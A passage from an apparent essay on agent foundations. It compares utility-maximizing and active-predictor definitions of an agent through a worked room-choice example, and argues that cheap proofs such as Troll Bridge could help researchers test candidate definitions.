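The definition of an agent leaves just as much open. Levine sets the utility maximizer beside a rival from neuroscience, the active predictor. Its goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to what the agent wants to see. Each policy gets the score

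expected value of −log g(observation) − information gained about the hidden state,

summed over time, and the agent picks a policy with a low score. For example, a creature that gives high probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Without the information term, this is the same as maximizing the expected utility log g.

The two kinds of agent can choose differently when the information term is included. Suppose g gives 0.6 to "warm" and 0.4 to "cold". An agent can stay in a room it knows is warm, or enter one that is equally likely to be warm or cold and find out which. Using natural logarithms, staying scores 0.51. Entering the other room has an expected surprise of 0.71, and subtracting the 0.69 of information gained leaves a score of 0.02. The active predictor prefers the lower score, so it enters the other room, while the utility maximizer stays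 unless it can use the information later. Both definitions are mathematically valid, but a theorem about one kind of agent may be false of the other.

Proofs that take little effort to produce could still help researchers choose definitions by making it easier to find out what each one implies. Troll Bridge is only a few lines of logic, and it showed that a plausible way of evaluating actions makes an agent refuse a safe crossing. A program that searched for definitions with such unwanted consequences could give researchers some of the quick feedback that critics say is missing. Finding out whether a trained AI system meets a definition, however, takes measurements as well as proofs.
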